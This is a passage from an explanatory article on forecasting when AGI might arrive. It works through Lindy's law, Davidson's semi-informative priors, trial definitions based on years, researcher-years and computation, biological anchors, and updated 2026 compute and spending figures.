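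Alexander adds that evidence should easily override these priors. A newborn has about a 0.05% prior chance of having been born in Los Angeles, but one who can see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should disregard that prior.

### Applying the law to the trend

In May 2026 Alexander applied Lindy's law directly to AI progress. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* responds to people who dismiss forecasts of rapid progress on the grounds that all exponential curves eventually flatten into an S shape, or sigmoid. Alexander agrees that they do, but argues that we can't infer from this when they will. His main example is a paper by a team from the Wharton business school. In early 2026 they fitted several curves to data on AI capabilities from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and predicted that progress would level off, but the next model released exceeded their curve.

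That result counts against the Wharton forecast, though a later flattening remains possible. Alexander's other examples are United Nations forecasts that falling birth rates would stabilise and energy forecasts that solar installation would slow down, both wrong year after year. He chose these because they are famous mistakes, so they don't show how often predictions of flattening fail. He also notes that airspeed records did flatten, rising through several generations of engine and then stopping at about 3,500 km/h.

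Alexander thinks the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand what drives it. For anyone who doesn't know what drives it, he recommends Lindy's law. He dates the current era of scaling, in which developers improve models mainly by making them larger and training them with more computation, from 2019, which makes the trend seven years old. By Lindy's law, it should last about another seven years and has a 2/9, or 22%, chance of ending within two. The calculation assumes a Pareto distribution, and he admits he doesn't know what that assumption means for AI.

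Alexander's 22% would fall only to 18% if the clock started in 2017, the year he gives for the first GPT model. Switching from the median to the mean changes the estimate more. Alexander writes that the trend should continue for another seven years "on average", but his 22% comes from the version of the law in which seven years is the median. If seven years is the mean, the chance that the trend ends within two years is 1 − (7/9)², or 40%.

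*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the other essay, addresses people who think large language models can never become AGI and a new paradigm is needed. Alexander estimates the wait for one from the ages of two earlier advances. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is nine years old, and modern deep learning, by his dating, is sixteen. By Lindy's law, an advance as important as the transformer has an even chance of arriving within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as important as deep learning, the figures are sixteen years and about five. He argues that even people who think a new paradigm is necessary should therefore give it a 25% chance of appearing within three to five years.

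Alexander considers two objections. The first is that the next discovery may take longer if researchers have already made the easy ones. He replies that fields also gain researchers, which tends to keep the intervals between advances roughly constant. The second is that a new paradigm might need years of development, as the transformer did in the five years before ChatGPT. He replies that developers spent most of that time scaling up, and that the computing power is now in place.

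Another possible problem is that Lindy's law uses only the time since the latest advance and leaves out earlier waits. His own list of milestones puts the multi-layer perceptron, an early kind of neural network, in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010, so the previous wait for something as important as deep learning was 43 years. A new paradigm might also fall short of AGI, as the previous ones have, so a 25% chance of a new paradigm within a few years means a smaller chance of AGI by that route.

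### What is it that has lasted?

These forecasts all come from the formula t/(a + t), and they differ only in what is supposed to have lasted:

| What has lasted | Age at the end of 2026 | What would end it | Even odds by the end of | Chance by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research without AGI | 70 years | AGI, or the end of the research | 2096 | 12.5% |
| The period since modern deep learning | 16 years | An equally important advance | 2042 | 38% |
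| The period since the transformer | 9 years | An equally important advance | 2035 | 53% |
| The scaling trend | 7 years | A change in the trend | 2033 | 59% |

A long past without AGI makes it look distant, but a long-running trend towards AGI makes it look close, because the trend will probably continue. Suppose that another seven years of the present trend would be enough to produce AGI. Lindy's law gives the trend an even chance of lasting that long, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2033 should be at least 50%. Applied to the absence of AGI, the same law gives 7/77, or 9%. These estimates can't both be right, and Lindy's law gives no basis for choosing between them.

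The 9% and 50% estimates rest on different information. Davidson's recluse, isolated since 1956, knows how long researchers have gone without AGI and can calculate the 9%. To get the 50%, a forecaster must have seen that AI systems are improving along a steady trend and have some idea of how far along that trend AGI lies. Lindy's law doesn't provide that distance, and the seven years in this example were an assumption.

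## Semi-informative priors: replacing Laplace's starting assumption

Lindy's law and Laplace's rule both leave out what people could have known in 1956 about how long AGI was likely to take. Davidson accounts for this knowledge with a lower first-trial probability, which the forecaster has to choose. He calls the result a *semi-informative prior* because the choice draws on common sense and the record of other technologies.

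A forecast of this kind needs four inputs:

- The *first-trial probability*, written 1/N, is the chance that the first trial produces AGI. It expresses how hard AGI looked before anyone had tried to build it.
- The number of *virtual successes*, v, sets how much each failure lowers the estimate. Fewer virtual successes mean a bigger drop.
- The *start date* is the year from which failures count. It should be chosen so that earlier failures tell us very little about the chance of success afterwards.
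- The *trial definition* is the unit of effort. Here it is a calendar year, though Davidson also counts growth in researcher-years and in computation, which raises the forecast.

Hardly any project succeeds in its first year, so, as Epoch AI notes, there are too few cases to estimate the first-trial probability directly. Davidson works backwards from longer periods. Mainly from how long other ambitious technologies took, he judges that AGI had about a 25% chance of arriving within its first 100 years of effort, which makes the first-trial probability 1/300. (Epoch AI's explainer gives his best guess for this input as 4%, but that is his calendar-year forecast for 2036.)

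Unlike Laplace's rule, working backwards also gives a forecast that doesn't depend on the time unit. Someone who counts in months and wants the same 25% has to choose a first-trial probability of 1/3589. There are then twelve times as many trials, each with about a twelfth of the chance, so the forecast for 2036 is the same.

### The formula and the central case

Like Laplace, Davidson assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance p of success. He represents his uncertainty about p with a *beta distribution*, a type of curve over the values from 0 to 1. Its height at p is proportional to:

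p^(v − 1) × (1 − p)^(f − 1)

Here v is the number of virtual successes and f the number of virtual failures. The first-trial probability is the share of virtual observations that are successes, v/(v + f). For this to equal 1/N, f must be v(N − 1). With N = 300 and v = 1, f is 299.

A real failure multiplies the height of the curve at p by 1 − p, which is the same as adding one to f. After n failures, v out of vN + n observations are successes, so:

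chance of success on the next trial, after n failures = v/(vN + n) = 1/(N + n/v)

In the central case, the chance of AGI in 2027 is therefore 1/370. Multiplying the chances of failure for the ten years to the end of 2036 gives:

369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379 = 369/379

With one virtual success, the chance of AGI within the next m trials is m/(N + n + m − 1). This gives a 10/379, or 2.6%, chance by the end of 2036 and a 74/443, or about 17%, chance by the end of 2100.

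Davidson's own figure for 2036, calculated from the end of 2020, was 16/379, or 4.2%. Both calculations run to the 80th year of effort, so they have the same denominator and differ only in the number of years remaining. All his forecasts for 2036 that use one virtual success shrink to five-eighths of what they were.

With one virtual success, the formula also gives a simple median. Before any trials, the chance that the first m all fail is (N − 1)/(N − 1 + m), which equals one half when m is N − 1. Someone using 1/300 in 1956 would have given AGI an even chance of arriving within 299 years, by 2255. After 70 failures, the median wait is another 369 years, so the even-odds date has moved to 2395, two years later for each failed year.

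### Why 70 failures change so little

The first-trial probability affects the forecast more than any other input:

| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, seen from the end of 2020 | AGI by 2036, seen from the end of 2026 | AGI by 2100, seen from the end of 2026 | No AGI by the end of 2026, seen from 1956 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 12% | 51% | 1.4% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 7.8% | 38% | 41% |
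| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% | 30% | 59% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% | 17% | 81% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 6.5% | 93% |
| 1/3000 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.4% | 98% |

Davidson prefers values between 1/1000 and 1/100, and thinks values outside the range from 1/3000 to 1/50 would be hard to justify. He accepts that a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more, and that he might have chosen the same numbers for a slightly easier or harder definition of AGI.

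The last column shows why past failure matters less as the first-trial probability falls. Under Laplace's rule, 70 years without AGI were very unlikely, so they cut the annual chance from 1/2 to 1/72. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, such a run was 81% likely, so it cuts the annual chance only to 1/370. Davidson compares this to arriving in an unfamiliar country and seeing no rain for ten days. A visitor who expected rain every other day should now put the chance of rain tomorrow at 1/12, while one who expected it one day in 50 should lower the chance only to 1/60.

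A forecast below 1% for 2036 needs a first-trial probability of about 1/1000 or less, and at 1/1000 the 70 failures have lowered the annual chance by only 7%. A sceptic with such a forecast therefore has to defend a belief they would have needed to hold in 1956, that AGI would probably take a thousand years. That belief accounts for nearly all of the low forecast, though the sceptic may cite decades of disappointment.

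### How fast to lose confidence

The number of virtual successes reflects how sure the forecaster was of the first-trial probability. The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who reviewed the report, linked this number to reference classes. If AGI clearly belongs to one class whose members were about equally hard, a forecaster can be confident of its difficulty and should use more virtual successes. The forecaster should use fewer if AGI fits loosely into several classes that differ widely in difficulty.

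The second column below is for an observer who starts with an annual chance of 1/100 and then sees 100 failures. The others give Davidson's forecasts for 2036 as of the end of 2020.

| Virtual successes | Annual chance after 100 failures, starting from 1/100 | By 2036, starting from 1/100 | By 2036, starting from 1/300 | By 2036, starting from 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/1100 | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.93% |
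| 0.5 | 1/300 | 6.4% | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 1/200 | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 1/150 | 11% | 4.7% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 1/110 | 14% | 5.1% | 1.6% |

Davidson favours values from 0.5 to 1. With a value of 0.1, 50 failures reduce the annual chance from 1/100 to 1/600, although 50 failures are not surprising if the chance really is 1/100. A drop that large would make sense only if people had known beforehand that AGI would be either very easy or very hard. With a value of 10, a century of failure barely changes the estimate. No forecaster has the many close precedents for AGI that would justify so small a change.

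With infinitely many virtual successes, the estimate never changes, so after 10,000 years of failure the forecaster would still give AGI a 1/300 chance of arriving in the next year. Even this choice makes little difference to the probability of AGI by 2036, which is 5.2%, compared with 4.2% for one virtual success. The number of virtual successes matters more over long periods. Starting from 1956, the probability that AGI takes more than 10,000 years is 3% with one virtual success and 12% with half of one.

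Davidson decided against fixing the total number of virtual observations (successes plus failures) because the same run of failures would then always lower the estimate in the same proportion. With 20 virtual observations, 20 real failures would halve both an estimate of 1/2 and an estimate of 1/500, even though they would be very surprising in the first case and expected in the second.

### When to start counting

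The Dartmouth workshop is the obvious start date, but Davidson considers others. In about 2000, a billion dollars could first buy as much computing power as he takes the brain to have, so earlier attempts may have been hopeless. The first digital computer dates from 1945, and philosophers began trying to represent rational thought with symbols in about 1650. One could even start in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work and AGI would automate all of it. Seen from the end of 2020, these dates give the following chances of AGI by 2036:

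| Start date | First-trial probability 1/50 | 1/100 | 1/300 | 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 19% | 12% | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| 1956 | 12% | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 1945 | 11% | 8.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| 1650 | 3.7% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 5000 BC | 0.23% | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.20% |
| 5000 BC, early years weighted by economic growth | 4.6% | 4.0% | 2.7% | 1.2% |

A late start date matters most for someone who also thinks AGI looked fairly easy, because it leaves out the earlier failures that would have lowered their estimate.

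The tiny figures for 5000 BC come from counting a Bronze Age year the same as a 20th-century year, when technology was advancing far faster. Davidson corrects this by giving each year a weight, scaled so that the average year between 1956 and 2020 counts as one trial. He tries three weights: world population, growth of the world economy, and growth of income per person in France. He uses France because it has long records and was near the technological frontier in both Roman and modern times. The nearly 7,000 years before 1956 then amount to 168, 220 or 139 trials, respectively, and the forecasts fall only moderately.

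With one virtual success, moving the start date back has the same effect as lowering the first-trial probability. Someone who starts from 1/80 in 5000 BC and counts 220 trials before Dartmouth reaches 1/300 in 1956, and from then on makes the same forecasts as Davidson. Even Laplace's 1/2, applied from 5000 BC with those 220 early trials, gives a 3.3% chance at the end of 2026 that AGI arrives by 2036. No plausible count of past failures brings the forecast close to zero unless the forecaster uses very few virtual successes.

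### Is AI research a series of independent trials?

The LessWrong commenter who rejected a constant p in response to Epoch AI's explainer thought the model worthless because it implies that the field is in the same position after every failed trial. Inventors in ancient Greece could not have made an electric light bulb even if thousands of them had worked at it for centuries. By the early 19th century, expensive, short-lived electric lights existed, and dozens of bulb designs had worked before Edison's. On this account, the first attempts at an invention have almost no chance, but success becomes nearly inevitable soon after the prerequisites are in place.

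Another commenter replied that invention is often a lottery. Edison tried thousands of materials for his filament, and would have finished sooner if he had happened to try carbonised cotton earlier. But this search was only the last part of a much longer history.

The light bulb is a good argument against a constant p. Davidson's estimate of p can only fall with each failure, but the chance of making a light bulb rose. Whether this undermines the forecast depends on what the forecaster knows. Someone who can see whether the prerequisites for AGI are nearly in place should expect it soon only if they are. The recluse who has been isolated since 1956 can't see this. If the threshold might come in ten years or five hundred, the recluse has to spread the probability over all those dates, and the result may look much like Davidson's curve even though no actual invention develops that way.

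Davidson's main reply, in an appendix to his report, is similar. He proposes dropping the trials and treating the formula as a probability distribution over how long AGI takes. The forecast then depends mostly on how hard AGI looked at the outset and how much the failures so far should change that view. He thinks a different distribution that kept those judgments would change the chance of AGI by 2036 by less than a factor of two. For example, if AGI had been as likely to arrive in each later year as in the first, the 4.2% would become 5.3%. An exception would be a distribution that treated 2020 to 2036 as special, but nobody in 1956 had any reason to do that.

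He admits the argument is not conclusive, and he lists nearly a dozen other distributions he did not test. Ord's rising hazard rate raised the Lindy forecast for 2036 from 12.5% to 23%, which is also just within a factor of two.

Davidson also suggests a cruder remedy, in which anyone who thinks AGI had no chance of arriving in the field's first ten years can start counting in 1966. But the real chance would not have jumped from zero in a single year, so he also built models in which it rises gradually.

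### AGI as several goals

In the *conjunctive model*, AGI requires several independent achievements, such as automating driving, teaching and consulting. Each has its own semi-informative prior, and the chance that all are complete by a given year is the product of their separate chances. This makes AGI very unlikely in the first few years. Its annual chance rises for some decades, then slowly declines.

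Davidson sets the inputs so that the chance of AGI in the first 100 years stays at about 25%. With two goals, this means a first-trial probability of 1/100 for each. The forecast for 2036, made at the end of 2020, is 4.2% with one goal, 5.4% with two and 6.9% with 100. Made at the end of 2026, it is 2.6%, 3.4% and 4.5%. The forecast rises with more goals because the total for the century is fixed, so a lower probability in the early years means a higher one in the later years.

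He also simulated a *sequential model*, in which the steps must come one after another. This lowers the early chances for longer and raises the later ones more. With ten steps, the annual chance of AGI overtakes the simple model's after about 50 years, then stays within a factor of about two of it.

The models give earlier arrival more probability when they treat AGI as more complicated. This counterintuitive result occurs only because Davidson had already allowed for the complexity when he chose 1/300. Someone who had not allowed for it should first lower the 25%, which could cancel or outweigh the increase. The models also don't specify how many goals researchers have already reached. They assume only that at least one remains, so it could be the only one left.

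The forecast depends heavily on how many goals remain. In an example Davidson gives, where each goal follows Laplace's rule, the chance of AGI by 2036, as estimated at the end of 2020, is 20% if one goal remains, 4% if two do and 0.8% if three do. The model treats the goals as independent, so the chance with three remaining is the same whether there were three goals to begin with or a thousand. Such independence is hard to believe in AI, where a single method has often worked on many problems. This is a reason to distrust very low forecasts that come from multiplying together the probabilities of achieving each missing ability.

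### Why the framework handles deadlines badly

Some forecasters are almost certain that AGI will arrive by some date but don't know when before then. The framework cannot express this belief sensibly. Suppose someone at the end of 2026 is 90% sure of AGI by the end of 2100. With one virtual success, the formula can match that figure only if the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 55%. Spreading the 90% evenly over the 74 years would make that chance 12%.

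The trouble is that the distribution is highest at the start and has a long tail, so to leave only 10% after 2100, the forecaster has to put a lot of probability in the first few years. Raising confidence in AGI by 2100 to 95% makes the problem worse, moving the even-odds date to 2030. For cases like this, Davidson recommends a uniform distribution between a start point and an end point, on a logarithmic scale if the end point is an amount of computation. His framework is for people who have no such end point and who think AGI might still not have been developed after centuries of work.

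### What the reviewers said

Open Philanthropy linked to three academic reviews when it published the report. Joe Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell, wrote in his review that the report was the most serious attempt at the question he had seen, though he would not bet money on its conclusions. He thought Davidson had paid too little attention to how the chance of success might change over time. It would change if there were a breakthrough, if a government were hostile to AI research, or if a country attacked a rival to stop it from building AGI first. He also expected that ten clever people would soon think of relevant factors the report had missed.

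Halpern's deeper objection was to expressing the answer as a single probability. A coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias both have a 50% chance of landing heads, but we are much less sure about the second. Davidson's framework captures that difference in the number of virtual successes, but the final probability doesn't show it. Halpern would keep a set of probability distributions, each with a weight, and choose the action that minimises the worst weighted regret.

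Davidson replied with an example of how this could change a decision. Suppose that investing in AI safety is worth 3 if AGI is near and nothing if it is far away, while not investing is worth 1 either way. AGI is near in one of five equally weighted forecasts. The expected value of investing is 3/5, so someone maximising expected value would not invest. But their maximum regret is 1 if they invest and 2 if they don't, so Halpern's rule favours investing.

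In a longer reply to Hájek and Strasser's review, Davidson discussed the independence of trials. When a reader later described the reviews as strongly negative, he answered that the passages quoted from their review and Halpern's were about excessive precision and the use of a single probability, not about whether his estimate was too high or too low. Robin Hanson's *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020) opens by contrasting ideal mathematical papers, where a reader who trusts the author can take the assumptions and conclusions from the introduction, with other papers, where the key assumptions are scattered throughout and the reader has to dig for them.

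## Measuring effort in years, researcher-years or computation

A forecast that counts each calendar year as one trial gives 1956, when perhaps ten people worked on AI, the same weight as 2019, when by one count 22,400 researchers published papers on it. If effort is growing fast, the next decade will contain far more of it than any past decade, and counting years does not account for this. Davidson therefore repeats his calculation with two other units, the work of researchers and the computation used to train AI systems.

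### Researcher-years

The obvious choice of trial is one researcher-year, but this unit gives odd results when the workforce grows exponentially. Most of the probability falls within a narrow window, so AGI might look much more likely to arrive after 50 years of research than after 30 or 70, though nobody in 1956 had grounds for such a precise forecast. And even after a thousand years of failure by an ever-growing field, the forecaster would think AGI as likely as ever to arrive in the next year.

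Davidson instead defines a trial as a 1% rise in the total researcher-years so far. Going from 1,000 to 1,010 is one trial, and so is going from 1,000,000 to 1,010,000. A field that grows at a steady rate then has the same number of trials every year, and a faster-growing field has more.

He justifies percentage steps with an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

rate of increase of A = δ × L × A^φ

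Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a positive constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects present research. If it is positive, earlier discoveries make researchers more productive, and if it is negative, ideas are getting harder to find. Dividing both sides by A^φ and adding up over time gives, for φ below 1:

A = k × R^(1/(1 − φ))

R is the total number of researcher-years so far, and k is another constant. If φ is 0.5, for example, A is proportional to R², so each 1% rise in R raises A by 2.01%.

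Good evidence supports the condition that φ is below 1. If φ were 1, technology would advance at an ever higher percentage rate as the number of researchers grew. But in the 20th century, the number of researchers grew exponentially while the percentage rate of progress stayed roughly constant.

The argument also assumes that every 1% rise in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, which is harder to defend. One could instead assume that equal absolute increases in A have equal chances, which would make each 1% rise more likely to produce AGI than the one before. Jones's equation doesn't settle which assumption is right, so Davidson relies on judgments about AGI. He doubts the alternative because impressive breakthroughs don't seem to become more frequent with each 1% rise, and he is unsure, by several orders of magnitude, how much progress AGI requires.

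The first-trial probability needs converting too. The figure of 1/300 a year came mainly from other ambitious technologies, and research on those was also growing. Davidson takes 4.3% a year as the typical growth rate, which is how fast the effective number of US researchers grew from 1930 to 2014. He sets the chance per trial so that a field growing at 4.3% gets the same forecast as it would if each trial were a calendar year.

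AI research has grown faster than that. At 11% a year, the rate he infers from counts of papers, each year contains 10.5 trials, compared with 4.2 in a typical field. A year of AI research therefore counts as about 2.5 typical years. The 64 years to the end of 2020 become 159, and the 16 years from then to the end of 2036 become 40. With the same formula as before, the chance of AGI by 2036 is:

40/(299 + 159 + 40) = 8%

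Calendar years gave 4%. From the end of 2026, they give 2.6%. If the 70 past years count as 174 and the ten remaining years as 25, the chance is instead 25/498, or 5%.

Both growth rates are uncertain. Davidson's sources give growth rates for AI from 3% to 21% a year, the highest being for attendance at the largest conferences. His 8% estimate would fall to 3.2% at the lowest rate and rise to 11% at the highest. Some research fields have grown by as much as 8.6% a year, and if that rate were typical, the 8% would fall to 5.1%.

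The increase also shrinks if growth slows. Davidson's longer forecasts assume that the number of AI researchers grows by only about 4% a year after 2036. On that assumption, the chance of AGI by 2100, as of the end of 2026, is about 19%, barely above the 17% from calendar years. If the 11% growth lasted until 2100, the chance would be 28%.

### Computation

For computation, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount used to develop an AI system, so a tenfold increase contains 231 trials. Davidson would rather count all the computation used in AI research, but that is harder to measure.

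Davidson starts the count from the computation that one dollar bought in 1956. By 2020 a dollar bought 11 orders of magnitude more, and OpenAI had spent about $4.6 million training its language model GPT-3. The largest training run therefore used about 3 × 10²³ operations, 17.7 orders of magnitude more than the 1956 starting point. Davidson assumes that the price of computation falls by another two orders of magnitude by 2036. The largest run then costs $100 million in his cautious case, which makes it 3.3 orders of magnitude bigger than GPT-3's, and $100 billion in his aggressive case, which makes it 6.3 orders of magnitude bigger.

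To get a first-trial probability, Davidson needs an exchange rate between research and computation. He defines X as the number of doublings of the computation used in the largest run that are equivalent to one doubling of total researcher-years. OpenAI researchers found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, by a factor of 44 in seven years. That is 5.5 doublings, and total researcher-years, growing at 11% a year, doubled about once in the same period. Davidson settles on an X of 5. He concedes that using this result breaks his own rules, because the recluse could not have known about ImageNet.

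At the outset, he gave AGI an even chance of arriving within 299 typical years of research, which contain 18 doublings of researcher-years. When X is 5, these are worth 91 doublings of computation, or 27.3 orders of magnitude. In the cautious case, the chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore:

3.3/(27.3 + 17.7 + 3.3) = 7%

With aggressive spending, the probability is 13%, but it would be 22% if X were 1 and 8% if X were 10. When X is low, fast growth can make up for a very low starting probability. For example, a first-trial probability of 1/3000 gives 0.5% if effort is measured in calendar years, but 8% if it is measured in computation, X is 1 and spending is aggressive.

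### Anchors from biology

Brains offer another way to guess how much computation AGI might take. Davidson's colleague Joe Carlsmith estimated that about 10¹⁵ operations a second might be enough to match a human brain. Combined with an estimate by Ajeya Cotra, this gives three quantities:

- **A human lifetime: 10²⁴ operations.** A brain performs about this many in its first 30 years, or roughly a billion seconds. The *lifetime anchor* gives AGI an even chance of arriving by the time the largest training run reaches this size.
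- **Evolution: 10⁴¹ operations.** This is Cotra's estimate for the nervous systems of animals over the whole course of evolution. The *evolutionary anchor* gives AGI an even chance of arriving by this point.
- **Two weeks of brain activity: 10²¹ operations.** Developers would probably have to run an AGI for at least two weeks to find its bugs, so this serves as a floor below which AGI has no chance.

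Davidson combines the evolutionary anchor with a floor of 10²¹ operations and counts failures only from that point, whereas for the lifetime anchor he counts them from 1956. As a result, the evolutionary anchor gives a higher chance of AGI by 2036 (22% compared with 16% in the aggressive case), even though it puts the computation needed for AGI far higher. GPT-3 used only about 300 times as much computation as the floor, so there had been few failures to lower the evolutionary forecast. The lifetime anchor had given roughly even odds of AGI by 2020, and its forecast falls because AGI did not arrive.

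For people who are almost sure that AGI will exist by the time a training run uses as much computation as evolution did, Davidson uses a *log-uniform* distribution instead. He spreads 80% of the probability evenly over the 20 orders of magnitude between the floor and evolution, or 4% each, and leaves 20% for larger amounts. This gives a 15% probability of AGI by 2036 with cautious spending and 29% with aggressive spending.

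These anchors are only guesses about scale, and Davidson says he doesn't literally believe the hypotheses behind them. He averages the log-uniform result with those from the exchange rate and the two anchors, giving the two spending cases equal weight. His central estimate is 15%, with a range from 2% to 25%.

### How much of the growth has already happened

Computation has grown much faster than in the cautious case, which implies a largest run of about 7 × 10²⁶ operations in 2036. Epoch AI estimates that in February 2025 Grok 3 became the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the largest run it lists, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶. The true record may be higher. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training computation of leading language models has grown fivefold a year, or about 10,000-fold since 2020, which would put the largest run near 3 × 10²⁷.

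If we take 10²⁷ as a round figure between these two, the largest run has grown by 3.5 orders of magnitude since GPT-3. That is slightly more than the total growth to 2036 in the cautious case, and 56% of the total in the aggressive case. The field went through about 4,100 trials between 1956 and 2020, or 64 a year, and has gone through another 800 since, or about 135 a year.

Spending passed the cautious figure at least ten years early. The most advanced models now cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. On a logarithmic scale, that is about halfway from GPT-3's $4.6 million to $100 billion. A chart by Dror Poleg that runs to July 2026 shows a tenfold rise since GPT-4 in 2023. Training costs are rising by a factor of 3.5 a year, and at that rate the largest run would cost $100 billion in about 2031.

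The number of researchers has probably grown more slowly than Davidson assumed, if publications are a fair guide. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts about 102,000 AI publications in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024, an average increase of 8.8% a year, and the increase in 2024 was only 6.3%. Replacing Davidson's 11% growth rate with 8.8% lowers the researcher-year forecast for 2036 from 5% to 4.4%. But publications are a poor measure of work at the frontier, because industry produced about 92% of notable AI models in 2025 but only 11.5% of publications in 2024.

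The last step is to guess the size of the largest run in 2036. The cautious case no longer works because the largest run has already passed the level it projected for 2036, which leaves no trials for the next ten years. Continuing the present trend doesn't work either. If costs kept rising by a factor of 3.5 a year, a single run in 2036 would cost about $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual output.

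Growth in training compute also faces nearer limits. Longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth since 2018, but Epoch AI expects runs to reach the longest worthwhile length, about nine months, around 2027. The top companies have also been taking a rising share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI argues that once that share is large, growth in these companies' compute will depend more on how fast the total supply grows.

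The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is now growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. If the largest training run grew at that pace, it would gain four orders of magnitude by the end of 2036 and reach 10³¹ operations. If chips' performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, a run of that size would cost about $90 billion, close to the aggressive case. The last column below assumes that the largest run grows by a factor of 2.5 a year. The other two are Davidson's forecasts from the end of 2020.

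| Method | AGI by 2036, cautious case, seen from 2020 | AGI by 2036, aggressive case, seen from 2020 | AGI by 2036, largest run reaching 10³¹, seen from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rate, X = 5 | 7% | 13% | 8% |
| Lifetime anchor | 9% | 16% | 9% |
| Evolutionary anchor | 13% | 22% | 13% |
| Log-uniform | 15% | 29% | 21% |
| Average | 11% | 20% | 13% |

The average is still close to the central estimate of 15%, although the window has shrunk from 16 years to ten. The calendar-year forecast fell by three-eighths over the same six years. The computation-based forecast changed less because the new scenario's increase in computation, four orders of magnitude, is close to the average of the two increases that Davidson expected over the longer window.

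The size of the largest run is an imperfect measure of effort, and it may be getting worse. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5, so by this measure GPT-5 would not count as even one trial. Yet OpenAI's spending on computation for research and development was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, and final training runs are only a small part of that spending. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's total spending on computation and infrastructure grew from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A count based on budgets like these would have included many trials that are left out when only the largest run is measured.

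### Do AI systems count as researchers?

In Jones's equation, L is the amount of research labour, and the mathematics is the same whether people or AI systems supply it. AI systems now supply a good deal. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time for every human workday by mid-August 2026, up from less than one in May.

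If an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, and the whole field worked like OpenAI, the research workforce would now be 4.1 times as large as a count of people suggests. If it then grew by 11% a year, the next ten years would contain as much progress as 51 typical years, instead of 25, and the chance of AGI by 2036 would rise from 5% to about 10%. If the agents' work grew fast enough to double total research labour every year from now on, the chance would be 20%.

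But an agent's workday is probably worth much less than a person's. In the six months to July, people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. High-level planning made up very little of the agents' output, and OpenAI expects research as a whole to speed up less than these measures suggest, because whatever the agents can't do becomes the bottleneck. Davidson's version of the equation also leaves out the waste from many researchers working in parallel. This doesn't affect his comparison of steady growth rates, but it would matter if the workforce suddenly quadrupled.

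Counting agents also uses information the recluse is not supposed to have. Their ability to do research tasks is evidence of how close AI is to AGI, and a forecaster who includes it in the prior can't use it again in a later update. The agents also run on computation, so a forecaster who averages the researcher-year and computation forecasts may count some of the same effort twice. It is simplest to count only people in the prior and treat the agents' work as later evidence.

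### Why extra effort also adds failures

More trials give AGI more chances to arrive, but each failure is evidence that AGI is hard to build. With X at 5, the chance that the next tenfold increase in the largest run produces AGI was 2.2% after GPT-3 and is 2.0% now. With the evolutionary anchor, it has fallen from 4.3% to 3.7%. The chance rises only under the log-uniform distribution, from 4.4% to 5.3%. That distribution assumes that AGI will probably arrive before training runs match evolution, so each failure leaves a smaller range of computation in which it could arrive.

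For the other methods, this limits how much steady growth can raise the forecast. If total researcher-years had doubled every year since 1956, each calendar year would count as about 16 typical years, but the past would also contain 16 times as many failures, and the chance of AGI by 2036 would be only 10%. Faster growth could never raise that chance above 10/80, or 12.5%, which is what Gott's rule gives. The forecast can exceed this limit only if effort grows faster in future than it did in the past, as in the example where research labour starts doubling every year now.

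The forecaster can also avoid the limit by leaving out the early failures. Starting the count in 2000 raises Davidson's central researcher-year estimate from 8% to 10% and his high estimate from 15% to 25%. Using half a virtual success instead of one lowers the same two estimates to 6% and 9%. These choices made little difference when each trial was a calendar year, because there were fewer failures to leave out or learn from.

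Davidson gives the three units equal weight, which produced an 8% probability of AGI by 2036 when he wrote. With the figures for the end of 2026, equal weights give about 7%. Researcher-years and computation require more speculation than calendar years but also use more information, and he thinks these considerations roughly cancel. Someone who chose 1/300 already expecting AI research to grow unusually fast should give calendar years more weight, because the other two units would count that growth a second time.

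## How long ambitious technologies took to build

Davidson bases his first-trial probability of 1/300 mainly on the record of other technologies. He places AGI among the ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. By feasible he means that a large share of experts think the technology possible eventually, and a reasonable share think it possible within decades. Ideally he would have measured how often such fields succeed. Instead, in a supplement called *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, he lists 11 advances to show how much research can achieve in a century:

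| Advance | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atom bomb | 1930: strong nuclear force unknown | 1945: first bomb | 15 |
| Molecular biology | 1927: role of DNA unknown | 1957: link between DNA, RNA and proteins understood | 30 |
| Antibiotics | 1900: mostly folk remedies for infection | 1962: most of today's antibiotic classes on the market | 62 |
| Flight | 1900: no sustained, controlled aeroplane flight | 1969: moon landing and jumbo jet | 69 |
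| Computing | 1945: first general-purpose digital computer | 2015: over 3 billion internet users | 70 |
| Particle physics | 1895: electrons unknown | 1970: standard model complete | 75 |
| Electrification | 1880 | 1960: complete in the US and Britain | 80 |
| Chemistry | 1789: Lavoisier defines an element | 1871: Mendeleev's periodic table | 82 |
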